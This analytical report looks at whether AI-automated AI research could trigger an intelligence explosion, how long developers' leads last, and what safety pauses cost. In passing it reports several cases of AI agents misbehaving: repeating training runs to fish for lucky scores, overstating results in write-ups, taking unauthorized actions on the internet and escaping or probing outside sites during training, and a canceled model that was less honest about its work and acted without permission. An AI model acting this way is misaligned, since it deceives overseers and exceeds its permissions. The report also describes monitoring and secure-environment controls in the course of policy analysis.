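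*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes a software feedback loop, in which AI improves training algorithms, synthetic data and ways of using finished models, without needing new chips. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* argues that copies of AI systems could add the equivalent of millions more. An intelligence explosion, in this sense, would compress years of progress into months or less.

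### A simple model of the feedback

Let A be the developer's software level, meaning how much research its models can do with a given amount of compute. Let R be all the research it has done so far, and K its compute. Then:

A = R^r

research added per month = K·A

The exponent r measures the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling cumulative research doubles the software level. If ideas quickly get harder to find, r is lower.

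To double A, the developer must multiply R by 2^(1/r), but once it has done so, it also does research twice as fast. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r - 1) times as long as the one before:

- **r below 1.** Progress slows down. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.
- **r equal to 1.** Every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential.
- **r above 1.** Progress speeds up. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 79 percent as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 29 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point.

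A follower three months behind, with the same r and the same fixed K, would be where the leader was three months ago and moving at the speed the leader had then. It would take exactly as long as the leader did over each later step, so the lead would stay at three months in all three cases, even during an explosion.

The lead in capability does change, because the amount of progress made in three months varies. The table assumes that the leader's software level starts at 1 and first doubles in six months. It shows how much higher the leader's level is than the follower's, and how long the leader takes to reach that level.

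| Leader's software level | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% higher (month 6) | 41% higher (month 6) | 44% higher (month 6) |
| 8 | 7% higher (month 42) | 41% higher (month 18) | 76% higher (month 15) |
| 64 | 1% higher (month 378) | 41% higher (month 36) | 182% higher (month 22) |

Compounding alone doesn't make a short lead permanent. If growth accelerates, the leader pulls far ahead in capability, but a follower that starts three months behind still reaches each level three months after the leader. When progress slows near some limit, the capability gap closes. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage, for example to win the customers and chips that the follower needs.

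### When the lead grows or shrinks in months

A leader with more compute does gain time. Suppose it has 20 percent more than the follower, and research speed is proportional to compute, as in the formula. At r = 1.5, the leader takes 22 months to raise its software level from 1 to 64 and the follower takes 26, so a three-month lead grows to about seven months. At r = 1, the lead grows to about ten months, because slower feedback makes the same increase take longer and gives the extra compute more time to have an effect.

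Based on Parrack's figures, research speed today seems to grow only as the square root of compute. Parrack expects a compute advantage to bring a greater speed advantage as AI improves, because chips will then run AI researchers as well as experiments.

If both developers keep buying chips, the follower has more compute at each stage than the leader had at the same stage, so it catches up in months. Epoch AI reports that total compute capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a three-month lead would shrink to about one month within a year.

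The follower may also learn the leader's methods, or rent the leader's newest model and use it for research. If they had equal compute, the leader and follower would then make research progress at the same speed. With r = 1, a three-month lead would shrink to about ten days by the time the leader's software level had risen eightfold.

A leader can stop rivals from renting its best model for their own research by keeping it to itself for a while. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview three and a half months before the public got a similarly capable model. By then, a rival three months behind would already have a model as good, so it would gain nothing by renting one.

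### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that such feedback has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. These staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though developers give it access and free tokens.

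METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

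Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and thinks someone who saw only the public models could still have explained the data as a single jump with Mythos.

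METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers." It evidently believes that some of what it has learned is still private and would help its rivals. METR could say what kinds of evidence it had relied on, and it described much of the redacted material as open to several interpretations.

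In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

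### How much faster are the researchers?

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for each researcher, because researchers do not control every source of progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Suppose compute and better algorithms each contributed half of past progress, as in the estimate from Ho and colleagues. If compute's contribution has not sped up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total:

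0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, research speed grows with the square root of labor, so tripling that speed takes nine times as much labor. If algorithms had instead accounted for 80 percent of past progress, which would be closer to Kaplan's account, they would need to improve only 2.25 times as fast, and that would take about five times as much labor.

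Cotra's own range is 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her guess to about 10, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic employees informally report a roughly 12-fold gain.

Such reports deserve caution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, in which the median respondent estimated a 4-fold gain in output from Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cited an outside estimate of 1.6-fold, which he thought would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold. He also pointed to a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and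 question framing.

Data on code don't rely on self-assessment, but they have other problems. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, the increase would still imply that researchers were more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

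Anthropic's most direct measure, published in September, is the share of its AI research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision. That share rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). If that 26 percent took employees no time and AI did nothing for the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require AI to help a good deal with the other 74 percent too.

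### Where the agents still fail

AI is best at research tasks that come with a clear target. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up 3-fold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

In a less narrow test, Anthropic had teams of Claude agents research how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and the agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

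Epoch AI tested whether models could also discover a useful new training method. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 no internet access and 3,000 hours of chip time each (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with SDPO, a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15 percent after Epoch AI adjusted for the slower training of Sol's method. It seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as fishing for better checkpoints. Both also overstated their results in their write-ups, so a person would have to check everything such an agent reported.

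Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Having the right idea was evidently not enough to reproduce the method, which suggests that copying published work still takes rivals some effort, even with AI agents.

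Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested open-ended research more directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional chip time. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

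The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, used small or artificial datasets, and stopped after spending less than half of the $3,000. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same faults on one of the questions.

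Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers. Still, the weakness they found matters for the feedback model, because if an agent stops with money left over, giving its developer more chips will not improve its research.

These failures don't contradict METR's estimate. People at Anthropic can choose the questions and leave the implementation to AI, which speeds up research without automating it. Anthropic also has newer models than the ones in these tests, and its data suggest that its models' judgment is improving too. The company had models suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another model, which saw how the session ended, rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model above the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Because Anthropic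 picked moments when researchers had chosen badly, the test does not show that Claude's judgment is better than theirs.

### Will compute or a shortage of ideas stop the feedback?

The formula A = R^r is an experience curve with research as the output, so we can estimate r from past progress. If research input grows 3.2-fold a year and efficiency 6-fold:

r = log(6) / log(3.2) = 1.5

With a 3-fold yearly gain in efficiency, r would be about 0.9. At MIRI's catch-up rate of 16-fold, it would be 2.4. These figures fall on either side of the critical value of 1, and both are probably too high because they include everything that improved over the period, even gains that came only from larger training runs rather than research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that the evidence on whether returns are high enough for runaway growth is inconclusive.

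The need for experiments also makes an explosion harder to reach. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, and the developer gets no new chips, better AI researchers speed up research only by a factor of √A. Since A = R^r, research speed then grows as R^(r/2), so progress accelerates only if r is above 2, which is true of only the highest of the three estimates.

Better algorithms also let developers run more experiments on the same chips, which lowers the threshold again. The threshold would return to 1 if experiments benefited as much as AI researchers did. But experiments may benefit less, because some of the most valuable methods, including the Transformer, show their full benefit only at large scale. James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss this obstacle in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Davidson does not expect a shortage of data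 to stop the feedback.

Models that use a single number for the software level also don't distinguish between having more researchers and having better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that in these models, enough first-year students could outdo Alec Radford, a leading researcher behind the early GPT models. It therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how efficiently AI does them. Until AI can do a task such as recognizing a dead end, people must still do it, and making AI more efficient only moves the bottleneck to them.

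Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and most progress is incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It adds that even if Claude never developed good research judgment, each person could direct far more work than before. But it also accepts that chips or electricity could limit progress.

METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data, and Lorica reports that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so outsiders cannot tell how METR weighed the need for experiments.

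### What to expect in the next few years

AI has probably sped up research substantially at one leading developer, but it's much less certain that the acceleration will compound. A single year at double speed could be the start of runaway growth or a one-time gain from coding agents. Cotra writes that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's measure of AI-led research and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027.

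Such extrapolations rest on very few data points, but recent forecasts have tended to be too low. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

So far the feedback has not given Anthropic a runaway lead. If Anthropic had moved at double speed for a year while its rivals kept to their old pace, it would probably be well ahead, even though it started behind OpenAI. But in October OpenAI shared first place and Google was close behind. The simplest explanation is that its rivals sped up too, which would fit GovAI's report that OpenAI's systems now routinely complete research tasks that would take the company's staff days. Part of Anthropic's gain may also have been catching up.

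For the next few years, then, leads among well-funded developers will probably still last months, but each month will cover more progress if the acceleration continues. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month lead will cover as much progress as a six-month lead did before, and a developer that delays a release by three months will give up twice as much progress. Leads are most likely to get longer as well if one developer gets much more compute than its rivals and keeps its best models and methods to itself.

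Outsiders might notice such a change late, because the public index excludes models that a developer uses only internally. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant skills are also getting harder to measure. CSET warns in *When AI Builds AI* that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or rule out, since nearly all the evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

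## How much time and compute does safety work take from a lead?

A developer can free up time or compute for safety work by releasing a finished model later, starting its next training run later, or moving compute from capability research to safety. These options shorten a lead at very different rates. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival that never slows down. If it stops for 75 days before each new generation of models, it loses its lead in two to three generations. If it moves a fifth of its research compute to safety instead, the lead lasts about four and a half years.

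### What the time and compute buy

Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and for alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend. The time given to these tests has varied widely. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its reasoning model o3, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. One of the GPT-4 testers told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

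OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but an automated test finds only the kinds of failure that its designers thought of. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had missed. The company suspended access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

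Outside testing often takes weeks, but it can delay a release by less than that because other work can continue in the meantime. According to OpenAI's safety report on o1, outside experts had access to successive versions of the model from early August to mid-September 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, so most of those six weeks fell during the end of development. Anthropic also continued its research during METR's 11-week review.

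Fixing what testers find takes more time. OpenAI says the UK's AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes, and others required OpenAI to further train the classifiers that detect misuse. Governments can also delay a launch. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for weeks after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns, and scheduled the release for July 9, 2026 (Holmberg 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

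Safeguards use compute for as long as a model runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors check every token a model produces and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI estimates that this system adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it monitors (running a model rather than training it). If half of a developer's research compute needed such monitoring, the system would use about a tenth of the total.

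Safety work can also inconvenience users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that safeguards on Astra, its most capable line of models, might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. A customer whose long task fails this way may try a competitor.

Security work mostly takes engineers' time. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security from April 2026. If each earned $350,000 a year, about what a junior researcher makes there, their pay would exceed $50 million a year, which is small compared with Anthropic's spending on compute. In the short term, the move probably slowed work on product features more than research, since these engineers had been working on products.

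Safety research, such as work on training more honest models, competes most directly with capability research for chips and scientists. The two are also hard to separate, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful.

### Late releases, late training runs and diverted compute

Suppose a leader finishes a model in January that its rival will match in July. The leader withholds the model until April but starts on the next one immediately. Customers see a three-month lead, but the technical lead is still six months. The leader can do the same with every later model, and the delays don't accumulate: each model reaches the public three months late.

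Delays in training add up, unlike delays in release. If the leader waits three months before starting its next training run, that model and all its successors arrive three months late. A second three-month wait makes the models trained after it six months late.

A late release still reduces sales, which can shrink the budget for chips. If a three-month delay cut a developer's research compute by 10 percent for a year, its research would slow by about 5 percent, based on the exponent of 0.51 derived earlier from Parrack's estimates. The developer would lose 19 days of progress, compared with 91 if it halted research for three months. Withholding the model also prevents rivals from training on its outputs and frees the chips that would have served it to customers.

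However, a late release protects the public only from harm after release. In the incidents that led to OpenAI's pauses in 2026, models caused harm while OpenAI was still training or testing them. OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. To reduce these risks, a developer has to slow training or spend more on controls.

Diverting compute to safety work slows research, but with an exponent of 0.51, research slows by a smaller percentage than the share of compute diverted, because a developer can give up its least promising experiments first.

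### How long would a six-month lead last?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. Take the middle of that range, 75 days, and assume that the developer makes no progress during the wait. Six months is about 183 days:

183 / 75 = 2.4 waits

After two waits the leader is 33 days ahead, and the rival passes it during the third. If each generation takes four months to build, not counting the wait, this happens about 14 months after the first wait begins. Three 60-day waits or two 90-day waits would use up almost all of the lead.

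For diverted compute, let k be the share of research compute that the leader keeps for capability research. Its speed relative to the rival is k^0.51, so each month it loses 1 - k^0.51 months of its lead:

time until the lead is gone = lead / (1 - k^0.51)

If the leader diverts 20 percent, k is 0.8 and the leader's speed falls by about 11 percent, to 0.892. A six-month lead then lasts about 56 months.

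| What the leader does | Slowdown in research | Three-month lead lasts | Six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverts 10% of research compute | 5% | 4.8 years | 9.6 years |
| Diverts 20% | 11% | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| Diverts 50% | 30% | 10 months | 20 months |
| Stops for 75 days before each generation | full stop during each wait | 1 full wait | 2 full waits |

The three-month column is closer to the typical lead among American developers.

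Diverting compute can also allow more safety work than stopping, for the same loss of time. A 75-day stop sets the leader back as much as diverting 20 percent of its research compute for 23 months. If the leader used all its research compute for safety during the stop, safety work would get 2.5 months' worth of that compute, compared with 4.6 months' worth from the diversion. But not all safety work can be spread out this way. Testers can't examine a finished model until it exists, and if the danger lies in using that model to build its successor, they need to finish before work on the successor begins.

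The most important assumption behind these results is that the two developers would otherwise move at the same speed. A leader with 20 percent more compute than its rival could divert a sixth of its compute and still keep pace. A leader with 3.5 times as much, as in Parrack's comparison of American and Chinese developers, could match its rival's speed with 29 percent of its compute and use the other 71 percent for safety or customers. It would keep its lead for as long as the ratio held, but it would have no spare compute against an American rival of the same size.

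The calculations also assume that spillovers do not change. If followers get part of their progress from studying the leader, they slow down when the leader does. If a rival slows by half as much as the leader, the lead in the 20 percent example would last about nine years. But spillovers could also hurt a leader that stops, because its rivals would have more time to absorb what it already knows before it learns anything new.

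The exponent matters less than these two assumptions, at least for small diversions. A leader that diverts 20 percent of its compute keeps its lead for 7.7 years if the exponent is 0.3 and for 3.5 years if it is 0.7. If AI takes over more of the research and speed becomes proportional to compute (an exponent of 1), the lead lasts 2.5 years.

A 75-day wait need not stop all progress. If the developer continued with smaller experiments and moved at half speed, each wait would use up 37 or 38 days of the lead, and a six-month lead would last almost five generations. But if the purpose of the wait is to stop a powerful model from speeding up research, continuing at half speed partly defeats it.

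### How much do developers spend now?

Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to the company's September snapshot, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research used about 12 percent.

Data from one week at one company is weak evidence, and the company paused some training just after that week, so the share may have risen since. The figure also excludes staff time and the compute used to serve customers, including any used to block misuse.

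Still, 6 percent is a useful starting point for the calculation above. If both the leader and its rival already devote 6 percent of their resources to safety, and the leader raises its share to 20 percent, its capability research falls from 94 to 80 percent of the total. The leader then progresses 8 percent more slowly than the rival, rather than 11 percent, and a six-month lead lasts over six years.

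A much larger shift appears in a proposal by Dean and Larsen (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It counts as capabilities compute anything that makes models more capable, even if it improves safety as well. In its illustrative example, a company cuts this from 66 to 20 percent of all its compute:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
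| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These numbers are hypothetical, but one of the starting shares looks realistic. Research with little effect on capabilities takes 4 of the 68 points that go to research, or 6 percent, the same share as Anthropic's safety work.

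With an exponent of 0.51, the cut would slow research by about 46 percent. A company that made the cut alone would lose a six-month lead in 13 months and a three-month lead in less than seven. This estimate is rougher than the one for a 20 percent diversion, because a developer that gives up more than two thirds of its capabilities compute may have to drop its largest training runs, and the exponent may not hold over such a wide range.

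Of the 46 points that the cut frees, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to classifiers and only 7 to research. If customers want that much more service, the company can earn more at first, even while it slows down. But its models would become dated compared with a faster rival's.

Growth in the company's total compute would also reduce the effect. If the total grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the industry, then after about 15 months a fifth of it would be as much compute as two thirds was before the cut. The company would then be doing as much capabilities research as before, though a rival that had not cut its share would be doing over three times as much.

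In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to put longer-lasting rules in place. They say they have little confidence in any particular detail.

### What happened when OpenAI paused

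OpenAI delayed its own work several times in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), a two-week pause that summer was the first time the company had stopped parts of development over safety concerns.

| What OpenAI held up | When | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | from late July | two weeks |
| Parts of Astra's development and release | from August | several weeks |
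| Training of its most capable models | September 25 to October 23 | about four weeks |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | planned for October | canceled |

The pauses followed incidents in which AI agents took unauthorized actions on the internet during training or evaluation. OpenAI had another reason to slow down Astra. On August 7 it determined that the model might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy, which required OpenAI to hold back development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

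More work stopped in the summer than the two weeks suggest. As of August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many smaller jobs were waiting for more secure computing environments. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research." But it let safety and alignment work move to the new environments first, and some training continued throughout.

The September pause was broader. An OpenAI employee quoted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) said that all inference for the company's most capable models had stopped, though ChatGPT and other public products kept running. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that OpenAI also decided to begin a new training run with more alignment training rather than restart the one involved. Much of the compute already used on the old run was probably lost.

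On October 23, OpenAI announced that it had resumed frontier training after tightening security and cutting off internet access (Reuters 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company spent the weeks of the pause building offline environments and having its strongest models try to break out of them.

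Three days into that pause, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at long tasks, but it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to act without permission (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The company said it would focus on making later, stronger models safer. It announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference (CNA 2026, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*).

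Customers did not wait long for a newer model. By November 23, OpenAI was bringing GPT-6.2 Sol, from another model line, to the chat section of ChatGPT, according to MacRumors (2026). That was eight weeks after the cancellation and at most about seven weeks after the canceled model's planned October debut.

The summer pause didn't visibly hurt OpenAI's public position, and by late October the company shared first place on Epoch AI's index. Google closed most of its gap in those weeks, but its best score rose by about seven months' worth of progress, which is too much for OpenAI's pause of a few weeks to explain.

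The October scores don't reflect the September pause, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra when that pause began. The pause's effect would appear in later models' scores, but it would be hard to detect. Four weeks without progress would lower a model's score on the index by about 1.1 points, and two weeks would lower it by half a point, so the loss from both pauses would fall within the margin of error for a single model.

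There was also no proper control group. Nolan reported that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents of its own. If both leaders lost similar amounts of time, neither gained on the other. Two weeks before Nolan's report, Anthropic had looked like a possible control, because Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had just insisted it did not need to slow down.

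Siegler mentions less flattering explanations for the slowdown, including a shortage of compute and a wish to spend less before going public. A company that had to slow down anyway would lose little by calling it a safety pause. The canceled training run and the work on new environments suggest that safety was at least part of the reason, but they don't show how much faster OpenAI would have moved without the pauses.

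The episode shows that a leading developer can stop some of its work for several weeks and still be at the front afterward. It is much weaker evidence about waiting 75 days before every generation, because that wait would be almost three times as long as the September pause and would recur.

### Can care save time?

The calculations so far assume that safety work only slows development. Parrack argues that slower development may add little or no time overall, much as a distance runner can finish sooner by not sprinting at the start. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks.

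OpenAI's own tests lend this some support. OpenAI writes that it re-examined the July incident and concluded that the safeguards already on its released products would have prevented it. The company had not applied those safeguards to all of its research. Extending them earlier would presumably have taken less time than the pause and rebuilding that followed.

We can estimate how much safety work would save as much time as it takes. The two training pauses lasted about six weeks in total. Diverting 20 percent of research compute to safety work for a year slows progress by 11 percent, which also amounts to about six weeks. So if the pauses had stopped all research, and the diverted compute had prevented both, the developer would have lost no time overall. Monitoring that used a tenth of research compute would delay progress by less than three weeks a year, so preventing the September pause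 alone would make up for the delay.

However, both conditions are doubtful. Some research continued during the pauses, which lowers the benefit of avoiding them. The September incident happened a month after OpenAI announced tighter security and wider monitoring, so spending more does not reliably prevent setbacks. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge. If unplanned pauses took six weeks a year, they alone would use up a six-month lead in a little over four years.

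The argument is strongest for monitoring and secure test environments, which slow research only slightly and address the failures that caused the pauses. It is weaker for a long fixed wait. A developer that trained two generations a year and waited 75 days before each would lose 21 weeks a year, more than three times what OpenAI lost to its two training pauses. The waits would save time overall only if they prevented much larger setbacks than those of 2026, such as a government shutting down training for months after an accident.

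An incident also delays a developer only if it stops work in response, or if a government or its customers force it to. A rival that carried on after a similar failure would lose no time in the short run, and much of the damage might fall on others. Parrack notes that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations about misaligned activity by its agents. The harm to those organizations is a reason to take care even when doing so saves the developer no time.

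## Will a developer with a lead spend it on safety, and can agreements help?

A developer with a six-month lead has time for a good deal of safety work if its rival is no faster, but may choose not to do it. In simple models of technology races, the leading developer is careful when its lead is large and when it would not mind much if a rival won. American developers are usually only one and a half to four months apart, and they have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor does. In 2026 many of their leaders began to argue for slowing down together, so that no developer would fall behind by being careful.

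### How a race wears down safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c - s wins, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

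A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 - e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and each extra win is worth s·e. But it also adds x to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs x/n. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

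s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1

With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning anyway, so it has less to lose by being reckless.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by a margin d. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s - d, which gives it an expected value of about s - d. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 - e). It therefore holds back as long as:

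s - d ≤ s(1 - e), or s ≤ d/e

The leader chooses a safety level of s = d/e, where d is its lead and e is the level of enmity, or full safety if d is larger than e. Doubling the lead therefore doubles the safety level, up to that maximum, and the same lead leads to more safety when enmity is low.

To see the effect of numbers and information, we can put µ = 1 and e = 0.5 into the formulas. The chance of disaster is then:

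| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capabilities raises the risk because it lets teams see when they have a reason to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts its safety if the second team is close behind, and a close second is more likely when there are more teams. The average gap between first and second place is a third of the range of possible capability with two teams and a sixth with five.

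Frontier developers are closest to the last row, since they can test each other's public models within hours of release. They may learn more through agreements. OpenAI published data on its training progress in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the data gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more important. In the model, publishing such data is a gamble unless an agreement follows.

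The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single race with a single prize, whereas AI developers release new systems every few months and the runner-up still earns money. The teams in the model also can't make agreements, though Armstrong and his co-authors suggest agreements as a solution.

### When a larger lead does not help

In that model, a follower that can't profitably win lets the leader finish. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) considers followers that may gamble. In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the technology as it stands or wait to understand it better. The most powerful version a state can build offers the best chance of winning, but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both.

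A follower that is very far behind has little chance of winning even if it is reckless, so it waits, and the overall risk is often at its lowest. A follower that is only somewhat behind may have a technology that works but that it poorly understands. If it badly wants to avoid losing, it deploys the technology anyway. The leader may then hurry as well, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. In this situation, the risk falls if the follower catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely. If the follower only moderately wants to avoid losing, it waits while it is behind, and the risk rises when it draws level.

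A lead of a few months over a capable rival could easily be the dangerous middle case, because the leader may use the time carefully while the rival cuts corners to catch up. The leader's tests don't make the rival's model any safer.

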